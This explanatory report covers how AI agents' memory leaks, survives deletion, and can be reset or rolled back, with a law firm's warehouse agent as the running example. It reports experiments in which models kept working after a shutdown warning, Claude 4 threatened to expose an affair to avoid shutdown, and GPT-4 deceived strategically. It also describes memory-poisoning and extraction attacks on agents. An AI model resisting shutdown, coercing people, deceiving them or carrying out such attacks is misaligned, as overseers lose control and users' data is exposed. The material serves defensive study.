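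Strict separation prevents these failures but also discards many useful memories. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about patients' records, using a shared memory in which one user had planted entries to mislead another. Complete isolation stopped the attack but removed 71.4% of the memories that legitimate questions would have retrieved. The paper's own method removed only 2.0%. It lets the agent read shared entries, but an ownership check blocks any tool call that relies on a patient number found only in entries under another user's authority. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but none of it ran. Without the ownership check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded.

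This protects actions better than it protects secrets, because the model still reads the other user's entry. The law firm should therefore keep a separate memory for each matter when it must protect client confidentiality, and use shared memory with checks on actions for material that everyone in the office may read.

### Extracting stored data by questioning

An attacker may be able to get private data from an agent's memory through prompts or tool responses. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes MEXTRA, an attack that used only prompts to extract private interactions from two designs of agent memory. It also describes SPORE, an attack in which a malicious tool's response causes the agent to put a user's memories into its next request to that tool. SPORE works even when each user's memory is separate, because the agent retrieves the right user's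 data but sends it to the wrong place.

An attack's success rate doesn't show how much data it extracts. ADAM, another attack in the survey by Lin and colleagues, uses each answer to choose its next question. An attempt counts as successful if it reveals at least one record the attacker hasn't seen, so ten successes out of ten could reveal as few as ten records from a store of 10,000, or 0.1%. Another attack, MRM-MIA, tests whether a record the attacker already has is in an agent's memory. Confirming this can be damaging by itself. A competitor who confirmed that the firm's agent remembers a particular warehouse would learn that a client was interested in it.

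Storing less detail helps keep personal data private. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising memories substantially reduced extraction and made personalisation only slightly worse. But summarising doesn't protect the details that remain in the summary, which may include an address.

Liu, Cao and colleagues, in *Topology Matters*, identify the pattern of connections between agents as a fundamental influence on how much personal data leaks. They planted synthetic data of this kind in one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract it over several rounds of conversation. The sub-agent that writes to the surveyor doesn't need a connection to the agent that holds the guarantor's details.

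### The right user's data in the wrong setting

The third failure involves what researchers call *contextual integrity*, the idea that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the setting in which somebody gave it. The guarantor gave her address for the lease, so it is appropriate to use it to serve a legal notice under the lease but not to give it to a surveyor.

*Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested seven frontier models on PersistBench, which measures whether models bring personal details into unrelated conversations. The study changed only how the memories were arranged. Sorting them into fixed subject areas reduced leakage between areas in six of the seven models, and choosing the areas to suit the memories reduced it in all seven. The warehouse agent could keep the parties' personal details separate from notes about the building, although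 a model that receives both sections can still combine them.

Combining memory entries can reveal something that no single entry contains. Suppose the client says in one run that he is unavailable every second Tuesday, and in another that he wants his sister added to the company's bank account. A third run processes an invoice from a cancer clinic that falls on one of those Tuesdays. An agent asked to explain the timetable might tell the seller that the client is having treatment. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) built 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive fact emerges only from records of several sessions, then gave agents ordinary tasks that didn't require that fact. Across six memory systems, the risk depended more on how the retrieved details connected than on which details were visible, so checking each entry for sensitive words would miss much of the risk.

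Agents can also draw out more data than users meant to give. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues cite, agents repeated or assumed personal details in their replies, and users responded with more information, which the agents saved. Suppressing these personal remarks weakened the cycle but kept much of the improvement in the agents' replies.

In HEAMS, another benchmark in that survey, a policy on what agents may recall reduced leaks but also made agents leave out information they had permission to share. In *PiSAs*, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve several users at once and concluded that the field needs better privacy strategies than the ones they tried.

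### Where deleted information survives

By the time the guarantor asks the firm to delete her address, the agent may have copied it to six other places.

| Copy | How the address could get there | Why deleting the original entry misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent describes the lease in its notes | The summary is a separate entry |
| Search index | The software makes an embedding of the text | Some indexes mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in the file |
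| Skill | The agent turns a letter to her into a template | The template has no link to the lease |
| Cache | A running instance has the address in its current plan | The instance doesn't reread the store |
| Backup | The firm copies the store every night | The copy predates the request |
| Log | The harness records the text that the agent read | The log exists to preserve what happened |

A skill can expose private information even when it contains no names. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared guide, which could reveal the direction of her unpublished work to a colleague.

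In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in mem0, a widely used memory system. They sent it six messages containing three secrets, such as a door code, and mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for the memories on each topic and deleted every match. Afterwards, no active memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

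*FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents in 732 conversations each and found that they stored details about users' health, families and backgrounds. Complete deletion substantially reduced leakage, but every agent still leaked some information.

### Verified forgetting

Since a deletion button can't show that information has gone, Lin and colleagues define *verified forgetting* by the results of tests. Let *X* be the information to delete, *F* the deletion procedure, and *q* a question drawn from a stated set of tests. The condition is:

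Pr[Expose(*q*, *F*(*M*ₜ)) = 1] ≤ ε

Expose equals 1 if the question recovers the information from the memory that remains, and ε is the highest acceptable probability. The firm has to choose ε, the questions and the attacker's access before it runs the tests. It also has to ask the same questions before deletion, because a question that never revealed the address can't show that deletion worked.

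Suppose the firm sets the limit ε at 1% and asks the agent 200 questions, and three answers reveal the address. The estimated rate is 1.5%, so the deletion fails. Even with no failures in 200 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, so the firm would need about 300 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1%. Questioning the agent also doesn't test whether someone could find the address in a backup.

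Deletion benchmarks test different parts of this problem, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on another. MemCut separately measures whether an ordinary search can still find the information and whether a model can recover it when given the surviving entries directly. Better search filters could improve the first result without deleting anything. After-DeleteBench compares agents that saw a secret and deleted it with agents that never saw it, to distinguish information left after deletion from lucky guesses. It also tests whether the secret gets back into memory and turns up in a later session.

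Bemula gives the agent a deletion request in ordinary language and tests whether it removes what the user specified and keeps unrelated memories. AUBench also tests whether an agent can recover deleted information through a tool. For example, the warehouse agent could delete the address from its memory and later read it again in the lease. *MemLeak* (2026), which is unrelated to the study of pooled memory with the same name, tests whether a fact deleted from one medium survives in another, such as a retained image.

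### LinEra: deleting everything derived from a source

Destroying an encryption key is a standard way to delete data that an organisation can't overwrite, such as old backups. The backup still contains the encrypted text, but nobody can read it. If each memory entry has its own key, the organisation can delete a single entry this way, but a summary of that entry has a different key and stays readable.

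Ameur and colleagues designed LinEra to solve this by making each derived entry's key depend on the keys of its sources:

*k*_d = *H*(*k*₁, …, *k*ₘ, *s*_d)

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of the sources, *s*_d is a secret value for the new entry, and *H* is a one-way function. The system never stores *k*_d on disk, so it has to recalculate the key from the sources whenever it loads the entry afresh. To forget the lease, it changes its master key so that it can still produce every source's key except the lease's. It then can't calculate the key to the summary or to anything derived from it, so it doesn't have to find and delete those entries or their backups.

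LinEra has to trace each entry to its sources. Its strict rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry as a source, even if the model didn't use it. A looser rule counts only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the entry's.

To test the design, Ameur and colleagues added 71 secrets to ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write memories from the conversations. They deleted the messages that contained the secrets, then gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

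| Method of deletion | Secrets that left a trace, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each entry | 67 |
| A separate key for each period | 67 |
| LinEra with the looser rule | 13 |
| LinEra with the strict rule | 0 |

The paper calls all of these recovered secrets, but in some cases the attacker learned only the topic, such as that somebody had a new door code. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 71 cases. All 13 traces found under the looser rule revealed only the topic.

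### Why whole-session summaries lose so much

The strict rule deletes many entries unnecessarily. Forgetting a random 1% of the turns in a conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it wrote notes from four turns at a time.

An entry survives only if all its sources survive. If each turn has a probability *p* of deletion and the entry depends on *k* turns, the probability of losing the entry is:

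1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 4, this gives 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%, which almost matches the measured result. For a loss of 73%, *k* would have to be about 130.

But a session in this dataset has only about 22 turns, which alone would give a loss of 20%. The rest of the loss, which is much larger, comes from feeding older summaries into new ones. Before writing about a session, the model also read the three most similar earlier memories, each of which depended on its own session and on still earlier memories. An average entry therefore depended on 181.5 turns. In a related analysis with a smaller model, counting only the turns in the current session reduced the loss from 74.8% to 18.9%.

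If every entry depended on 181.5 turns, the formula would predict a loss of 84%. But entries depend on different numbers of turns, which lowers the average loss. For example, two entries that depend on 180 turns each have an average 84% chance of loss, while one that depends on 20 turns (18%) and one that depends on 340 (97%) average 57%. Using the real distribution, Ameur and colleagues predict 77.2%. The remaining gap of about four points could be chance, because they averaged only three random selections of turns and results vary a lot between selections. In the answer-quality test, forgetting 1% erased 63% of the session-based memories.

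That test measured how well the model could answer questions from the remaining memories, leaving out questions whose evidence the user had deleted. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| F1 score | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| After forgetting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
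| After forgetting 1% and rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| After forgetting 10% of turns | 2.0 | 26.6 |

Small windows gave better answers than whole sessions even before deletion, and rewriting the lost memories restored the scores for both. For whole sessions, this meant reprocessing 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one GPU. However, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word with small windows, compared with 60 with whole sessions. Small windows reduce the downside of LinEra, but in a system with a separate key for each entry, they raised the number of secrets that left a trace from 67 to 69.

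The warehouse agent's main summary draws on 200 documents, so under the strict rule, forgetting any one of them would erase the summary. If the agent kept a short note on each document and built the summary from those notes, the summary would still be erased, but the agent could rebuild it from the other 199 notes without rereading the folder. Existing software may need changes to work this way. With mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages, LinEra left only three of 130 memories after one deletion request.

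LinEra's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the model's weights, copies made before the deletion request, or a second document that gives the same address. It also assumes that the attacker never obtained the old master key. If the firm's nightly backup includes that key, anybody with the backup can read the deleted entries. The record of which entries came from which stays unencrypted, so an attacker can see that a deleted document existed and how many entries depended on it.

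### The right to erasure and the duty to keep logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a conditional right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for. It does not apply when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when the organisation needs it for legal claims. The law firm may therefore have good grounds to keep the lease itself, but it would have more trouble justifying a copy of the guarantor's address in an agent's working notes.

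Logs are harder to classify. If the agent counts as high-risk, the AI Act's six-month rule for logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR in turn makes an exception where another law requires the data. Because each law makes an exception for the other, the firm can't settle the question by deciding which one ranks higher. It has to decide whether the log needs the address at all. The AI Act's duty to record events doesn't by itself require a copy of every document the agent reads.

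Security advice favours keeping more data. Microsoft recommends logging every time an agent creates, reads, updates or deletes a memory, and keeping enough history to investigate incidents and restore earlier states. It acknowledges that organisations must balance this against privacy and the principle of collecting only necessary data, but doesn't specify where the balance lies.

### Hashes, keys and separate retention periods

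One partial solution is to log a hash of each document instead of its contents, as the receipt for an email does. This protects a long lease well, but an attacker can recover short data by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, which a computer testing a million per second would exhaust in 100 seconds. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this as long as the random value stays secret, and the firm can destroy that value when it has to erase the data. However, an investigator can't learn from a hash what a document contained once every copy has gone. A hash that the firm can still link to the guarantor may also count as her personal data.

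Encrypting the log's contents under separate keys preserves more evidence. The firm can read an entry during an investigation and destroy its key later, which also makes backup copies of the entry unreadable. The log's hash chain can cover the encrypted text, so destroying a key doesn't break the chain. Ameur and colleagues argue that an operator using LinEra could show that no key to the deleted data exists anywhere, but their proof shows only that the remaining keys can't decrypt the data. Someone could have copied an old key, so the firm would still need evidence about how it stored its keys and who had access to them.

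The firm can also set separate retention periods. It might delete the agent's working notes when the purchase completes, keep the contents of its logs for six months, and keep the bare record of actions and approvals for longer. This limits how much data is exposed at any time, but the guarantor's address could stay in the log for up to six months after the firm deleted it from the agent's memory. During that period, the agent must not be able to search the log, or it could copy the address back into its notes. Restoring an old snapshot could also bring the address back, so Lin and colleagues require that deletions made after a snapshot still apply when it is restored.

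With these measures, the firm could tell the guarantor that it had removed her address from the agent's notes, index and templates, that it was keeping the lease for possible legal claims, and on what date it would destroy the key to the remaining log entries. It couldn't promise that no copies of the address remained, because the bank still has its copy of the lease.

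## Can an agent with memory be reset or shut down?

On day 33, the law firm decides to reset the warehouse agent. A sub-agent has sent the bank a lease that nobody approved, and an earlier run told the insurer that the roof dates from 2024. The supervising lawyer can click "stop" in the agent's window, but that ends only one run. Two copies of the agent are working, the sub-agent is still active, and on day 25 the correspondence copy scheduled a progress email to the bank for every Friday.

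Ending every run doesn't reset an agent if its memory store is intact. A running instance can also keep working after the store is cleared, using the text in its context window.

### A full reset, step by step

The firm has up to six things to do, roughly in this order.

| Step | What the firm does | What survives if the firm skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the process | Ends the current run and prevents the harness from starting another | The run continues with its old context and can save its contents to memory again |
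| 2. Revoke credentials | Withdraws the agent's access to email and files, and its right to renew that access | Any instance the firm has missed can still email the bank |
| 3. Cancel scheduled work | Deletes the Friday email and empties any queue of pending tasks | On Friday, the scheduler starts a new run |
| 4. Stop copies and sub-agents | Uses its lineage records to find every instance descended from the original | The summary copy keeps writing to the shared store |
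| 5. Clear or roll back stored state | Restores an approved version of the memory, files, indexes and caches | The next run reads "New roof in 2024" |
| 6. Retire the model | Removes the model from the harness's settings, if the model itself is at fault | The next run has the same weaknesses, such as a tendency to record guesses as facts |

Clearing stored state has to wait until nothing can write to it. Suppose the firm clears the store at 10:00 and stops the correspondence copy at 10:05. If that copy saves its notes at 10:03, the roof note is back before the reset is over. Making the store read-only at the start of the reset prevents this.

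The firm should stop processes and revoke credentials at the same time, because its register may not list every sub-agent. Revoking credentials also limits unlisted sub-agents that need the firm's systems to act. Tokens the agent already holds may work until they expire, so the firm should also block the agent's account at the mail gateway.

The stop control should work from anywhere and act on the harness or the machine, because the model may not comply with a message telling it to stop. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails while she typed instructions to stop.

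Replacing the model is often unnecessary for a reset and is never enough on its own, because it leaves the memory store in place. The firm already replaced the model on day 18, and the new model received the roof note along with everything else in the store.

After these steps, the firm starts one new instance without email access and gives it the standing instructions, the approvals list, the lawyer's correction to the completion date and the original documents. Before restoring email access, someone at the firm asks the instance how old the roof is and what the bank may receive. If it answers that the roof dates from 2024, some copy of the old note has survived.

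### Emails and other outside effects

After this procedure, the bank still has the lease in its inbox, and the insurer still has the wrong date. The firm can ask the bank to delete the lease and can send the insurer a correction, but somebody at the bank may already have read the lease.

A reset can make such mistakes harder to correct, because the new instance has no record of them. Before clearing anything, the firm should use the gateway's log to list what the agent sent and give the list to a person who can decide what to fix.

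*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats outside effects separately. When somebody withdraws a stored belief, the system finds everything recorded as derived from it and handles each item by type. It revokes derived beliefs and sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from sound sources. It logs an obligation to compensate for a reversible action, but it can only log an irreversible action as "leaked". If the lawyer withdrew the roof note, the system would log the email to the insurer as leaked.

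MemTX also tries to prevent such cases by blocking irreversible actions while new entries are still awaiting validation. Li and colleagues used software to check about 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found no violations of the rules for blocking and repair. That result covers the system's bookkeeping, so it doesn't show that anybody carries out the compensation. The system also can't repair an entry if nobody recorded where it came from.

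### Why the reset must cover files

An agent that can write files has a second memory, whether or not anyone intended it. The warehouse agent has left draft letters in the matter folder, a template in the firm's document library and an account number in the contacts database. A later run that opens any of these can pick up old information even after the firm has emptied the memory store.

Lin and colleagues count files, working summaries, pending plans and cached state as part of an agent's memory when they carry the relevant information. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some agents misaligned and found that these agents could pass goals to later, ordinary agents through stored state, including through files when there was no memory tool.

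A reset is much easier if the agent has its own working folder and read-only access to the client's originals, because the firm can then replace the whole folder. If the agent's files are mixed with the originals, somebody has to work out which files the agent wrote or changed, and the firm's staff may have edited some of them since.

### What rollback has to restore

Clearing everything also discards a month of useful notes, so the firm may prefer to go back to a time before the mistake. Lin and colleagues define what a correct rollback would do:

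*L*(rollback(*M*ₜ, *t*₀)) = *P*ₜ(*L*(*M*ₜ₀))

Here *M*ₜ is the current stored state, and *t*₀ is an earlier time for which the firm has kept a recovery point. *L* selects the live memory, which is everything the agent can use, including its indexes and caches. *P*ₜ applies the deletions and access restrictions now in force. The state after the rollback must equal the earlier state with all later deletions and withdrawn permissions applied to it. This must hold for every recovery point the firm offers.

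Suppose the firm has a snapshot from day 8 with four entries: the completion date of 28 August, the lawyer's preference for short emails, a summary of the survey, and the guarantor's home address. A junior lawyer had access on day 8 but left the matter on day 20. On day 31, the firm erased the guarantor's address at her request.

A plain backup would restore all four entries and the junior lawyer's access. A rollback that meets the definition would restore only the first three, and he wouldn't be able to see any of them. Either way, the roof note would be gone, because the client didn't mention the roof until day 9.

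Restoring a plain backup brings back data erased since it was made, because the backup has no record of later deletions. The firm has to keep its list of deletions outside the backup and apply it before any agent can read the restored store. The list should identify entries by number, since a list of deleted addresses would itself preserve them. It also has to cover entries derived from the deleted ones.

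Under this definition, the restored state doesn't include later corrections. Rolling back to day 5 would bring back the completion date of 14 August, because the lawyer's message on day 6 was neither a deletion nor a change in access. Rolling back to day 8 would remove any note of the condition she set on day 11. The firm would need to re-enter the corrections and rules made since the recovery point, which is easier if it keeps approvals outside the agent's memory. The rollback doesn't change the audit log, so an investigator can still trace what the agent did between the recovery point and the rollback.

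### Restoring a whole snapshot

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's entire memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can choose a version by number or describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to go back to before the client mentioned the roof. If the user describes it, the system searches short descriptions of what changed in each version and picks the best match. It then restores that snapshot, deletes all later versions and updates the search index.

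In the main test, Su and colleagues gave an agent a whole history, rolled its memory back to an earlier point, and asked it questions. The agent should answer as if the events after that point had never happened. The table shows the results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on LoCoMo conversations.

| What the model received | Score for answers (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The full history, with an instruction to answer as if rolled back | 20.6 |
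| Search results from the store, without a rollback | 27.1 |
| Memory after a ChronoMem rollback | 38.5 |

Removing later material therefore worked better than telling the model to disregard it. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

ChronoMem was much worse at finding the right version. It ranked the correct one first for 20.5% of the LoCoMo requests and in the top five for 38.9%. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the share ranked first is 33.4% in the paper's results table but 39.4% in its text. A nearby version can still support a good answer because it contains most of the same facts, but a version saved one step too late would include the entry the firm wants to exclude. The lawyer should choose a snapshot by its date or number and look through it before restoring it.

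ChronoMem also falls short of Lin and colleagues' definition. Its published rollback procedure has no step that reapplies later deletions, so restoring the day 8 snapshot would bring back the guarantor's address. It updates the search index separately, after restoring the main store, and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. If the update failed, a search might still return the roof note. Because the system deletes later versions, a firm that goes back too far can't go forward again unless it has kept its own copy. ChronoMem doesn't try to undo effects outside the memory.

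### Repairing only what the error affected

Rolling back to day 8 to remove one note would discard 25 days of work. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a more selective method, which begins once somebody has identified the faulty entry:

1. Use the agent's records to build a graph of which entries, claims, plans and actions depended on which others.
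2. Follow the links forward from the faulty entry to everything it may have influenced.
3. Keep any affected item that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. Delete the faulty entry and set aside unsupported entries that repeat its content.
5. Redo only the affected steps that could have changed the agent's final answer.

The tests used 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each, the researchers planted at least one faulty memory that changed the agent's answer. A case counts as *recovered* if the repaired agent gives the right answer. *Recurrence* is the share of recovered cases that fail again when the agent repeats the last request with the repaired memory. The final column combines recovery and recurrence.

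| Method | Recovered | Recurrence | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Full memory reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| A model reviews the failure and plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
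| Selective repair, redoing every repeatable step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Selective repair corrected the most answers at first, but repair planned by a model did slightly better when the request was repeated. The difference is about eight cases out of 150 in a single run, so it could be due to chance. Redoing every repeatable step produced the most lasting repairs but took about four times as many model calls.

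The full reset did badly because it also deleted sound memories that the right answers depended on. The recurrence after it can't have come from a surviving faulty memory, since the store was empty. Some of the recurrence under the other methods may also come from missing information or chance.

Most of the failures that recurred after selective repair came from stale records, which remain when an update or deletion fails. Of the stale cases repaired this way, 78.1% failed again. The old completion date is a stale record, so after a repair the firm should check that the store contains 28 August and no longer contains 14 August.

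The experiment provides little evidence about derived entries. The method checked 143 of them, classified 141 as independently supported and set none aside. Its test for support is lenient, because an entry needs only one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of it. Suppose the maintenance budget draws on the roof note and the survey, which supports only the heating costs. The budget would stay in use with no money for the roof, much as the descendants of a harmful skill can remain after it is deleted.

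Wang and colleagues also tried 50 harder cases, most with several planted faults. Selective repair recovered 68.0% of them, with a recurrence rate of only 5.9%. Repair planned by a model recovered 26.0%, and a full reset recovered 6.0%. They caution that neither set of results predicts performance in real use. Both sets also depend on the assumption that somebody has found every fault and that the agent's records of dependencies are complete.

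### Withdrawing first and repairing later

During a repair, a new run might read an entry that the repair hasn't reached. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first withdrawing everything derived from the changed source. It then tries to rebuild the withdrawn entries from sound material, and returns an entry to use only if the entry passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

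Zhao and colleagues compared MEMOREPAIR with six existing memory systems, including Mem0. After somebody deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool that stored procedures relied on, the existing systems could still serve between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries. MEMOREPAIR served none. Its design guarantees this if the record of derivations is complete, so the more informative result is how much useful memory it could restore.

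| Repairable entries returned to use | Tool-use benchmark | Long-term memory benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| After a correction | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| After a deletion | 22.4% | 5.1% |

Trying every possible repair would have raised the figures for deletion to only 24.6% and 5.5%. There was often too little sound material left to rebuild from. This is less of a problem for the warehouse agent because the firm still has the 200 original documents.

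If the firm knows which entry is wrong and has complete records of what came from it, selective repair preserves the most work. Without those records, restoring a snapshot from before the mistake is safer. If the firm can't tell when the trouble began, it should clear the agent's memory and working files and rebuild from the originals.

### Could memory make an agent resist being stopped?

These procedures assume that the agent doesn't interfere with them. One theoretical reason to doubt this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for many different goals. An agent can't finish its task if it is shut down, so it could have a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the task is, even if it has no desire to survive.

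*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a formal version of this argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Let *U* be the outcome the agent expects if nobody presses its shutdown button, and *P* the outcome it expects if somebody does. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers *U* will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers *P* will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

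Thorstad responds by distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones. His dog would rather keep what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to finish its work but still stop when asked. He also argues that an agent usually has several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, could outweigh the advantage of continuing.

Memory could strengthen or weaken an agent's preference to avoid shutdown. An agent with a month of unfinished work on record may have more to lose from a shutdown than one whose task ends today. But with a good memory store, a shutdown disrupts the task less, because a successor can pick up where the agent stopped. The theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

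### Shutdown experiments

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model used a command to request the next problem. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

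Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance sharply for GPT-5 (to 0%) and o3 (to 2%), but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction specified that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading models and can be difficult to eliminate. According to BlueDot's account of the dispute, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than self-preservation did. Thorstad reports that the DeepMind researchers tested three leading models with instructions that explained exactly how to comply, and found no resistance. The models also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable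 system.

Thorstad also advises caution because the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and because he attributes most of the problem to Grok 4. But Grok 4 stood out only when the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, all three usually resisted.

The two interpretations are partly compatible. A model may resist because it prioritizes its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and still have no general drive to survive. Clearer instructions can then solve the problem in that setting. The three models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

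The experiment supports adding a rule at the law firm that shutdown takes priority over any task. But the rule would be text in the model's context, and a summary could omit it like any other instruction. The firm still needs a stop control that works without the model's cooperation.

In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. An agent could get the same kinds of information from a memory store, but this experiment didn't compare agents with and without one.

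### Lasting personas

Continuity can also include a *persona*, a described character with a name and a history. A persona might affect how a model responds to a threat of shutdown even if the model's notes contain nothing else.

*When Personas Become Self-Relevant*, a draft study, describes the assistant's persona to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in either an "attached" or a "detached" way. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases gives a direction that serves as a scale. The study then measures how far threats of shutdown, replacement or reputational damage move the model along that scale, both with prompts and after further training.

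This design tests whether attachment to a persona changes the model's internal reaction to a threat, not whether an agent would obstruct a shutdown. A shift in internal activity doesn't necessarily lead to action.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of memory. A suitable test would give the same model the same task and the same shutdown request under four conditions:

| | No persona | Lasting persona |
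|---|---|---|
| **No stored notes** | Baseline | Effect of the persona alone |
| **Notes from earlier runs** | Effect of memory alone | Effect of both together |

The notes would have to omit shutdown, because otherwise the effect of memory could not be separated from the effect of advance warning. Researchers could also tell half the agents that a successor would receive their notes, to test whether a reliable handoff makes them more willing to stop.

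### Retired models

A developer retires a model when it stops offering the model to users, and may then delete the weights or keep them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

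Preserving a model is different from running it. Stored weights are a file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer and gives it input. Anthropic's commitment keeps it possible to run a retired model again, but doesn't require anybody to do so.

Preserving a model doesn't preserve an agent. To restore the warehouse agent as it was on day 17, the firm would need the old weights, the harness, the memory store and working credentials, and the model's provider has only the weights. If the provider deleted them, the agent's notes would still be in the firm's store, where another model could read them.

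Old weights can be useful after an incident, because an investigator can rerun the model on the same inputs and study its responses. They also need protection, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's controls. A simpler precaution for the firm is to block its harness from calling models the firm has stopped using, even if the provider still offers them.

Anthropic made the commitment partly because some of its models had acted to avoid replacement in tests. A promise of preservation might make such behaviour less likely, but the experiments Thorstad describes don't test this. In the DeepMind experiment, the models complied even when told that they would be wiped, so there was no resistance for a promise to reduce.

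## How much continuity should agents have?

After the reset on day 33, the law firm has to decide how much memory to give the warehouse agent. Researchers' proposals range from agents that forget each task to agents that persist indefinitely.

### Four positions

An agent that resets after each task is the easiest kind to reason about. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that a designer can judge such an agent by whether its current prompt is clean and whether it has authority for its current tool calls. An old permission can't resurface, because nothing from earlier tasks is left. The survey covers agents that keep state, so it describes this design without defending it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) comes closer to defending it by arguing for AI services with bounded tasks, such as translating text or driving a car.

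Others accept lasting memory if people can read and control it. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, has in mind agents that nobody can watch constantly, such as robots far from their operators or software running a power grid. Kasneci and Kasneci combine this position with the previous one by recommending "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default.

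A third group would keep rich memory and have software check it. *DriftGuard* (2026) treats lasting memory as already standard in coding assistants, web agents and personal assistants, and proposes testing during a run whether memory has changed the agent's behaviour. Lam and colleagues would check changes to the memory store.

Finally, in *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) wants agents to continue from one task to the next so that they can do whole jobs. Today, people or the harness decide when an agent starts, retries and stops. Shkolnikov would move some of those decisions into a lasting "drive" inside the agent, while outside controls would still determine which actions it may carry out.

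### DeChant's benefits and risks

*Episodic memory* is memory of particular events that one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. DeChant counts an agent's record as episodic if it combines what happened, when and where, so the warehouse agent's session log fits the definition better than its note of the completion date.

He expects such records to help people monitor agents and explain their actions. A government or company could also inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody was using the agent for a forbidden purpose, such as a military one. Developers can also withhold an agent's history from it more easily than most other information. They can't reliably delete facts from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up public information again, but it can rarely find information about its own past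 elsewhere.

The same records could help an agent deceive people, because to keep up a long deception it must track what it has done and what it has told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about lasting memory, since the scratchpad also let the model plan within a single task.

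Memory could also improve an agent's *situational awareness*, its information about its own circumstances. An agent with a record of past safety audits might work out when they happen and behave differently at other times. An agent might also retain things its user wants it to forget. DeChant warns that one member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on another, and that companies and governments could use agents' memories similarly.

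Nobody can fully predict what an agent will store or how it will reuse those memories. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake, the robot enters the neighbour's flat because it didn't notice that the owner had asked permission. Examples in a model's input can also override its safety training, and DeChant suggests that a collection of recalled episodes could do this by accident.

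### Four principles and self-written notes

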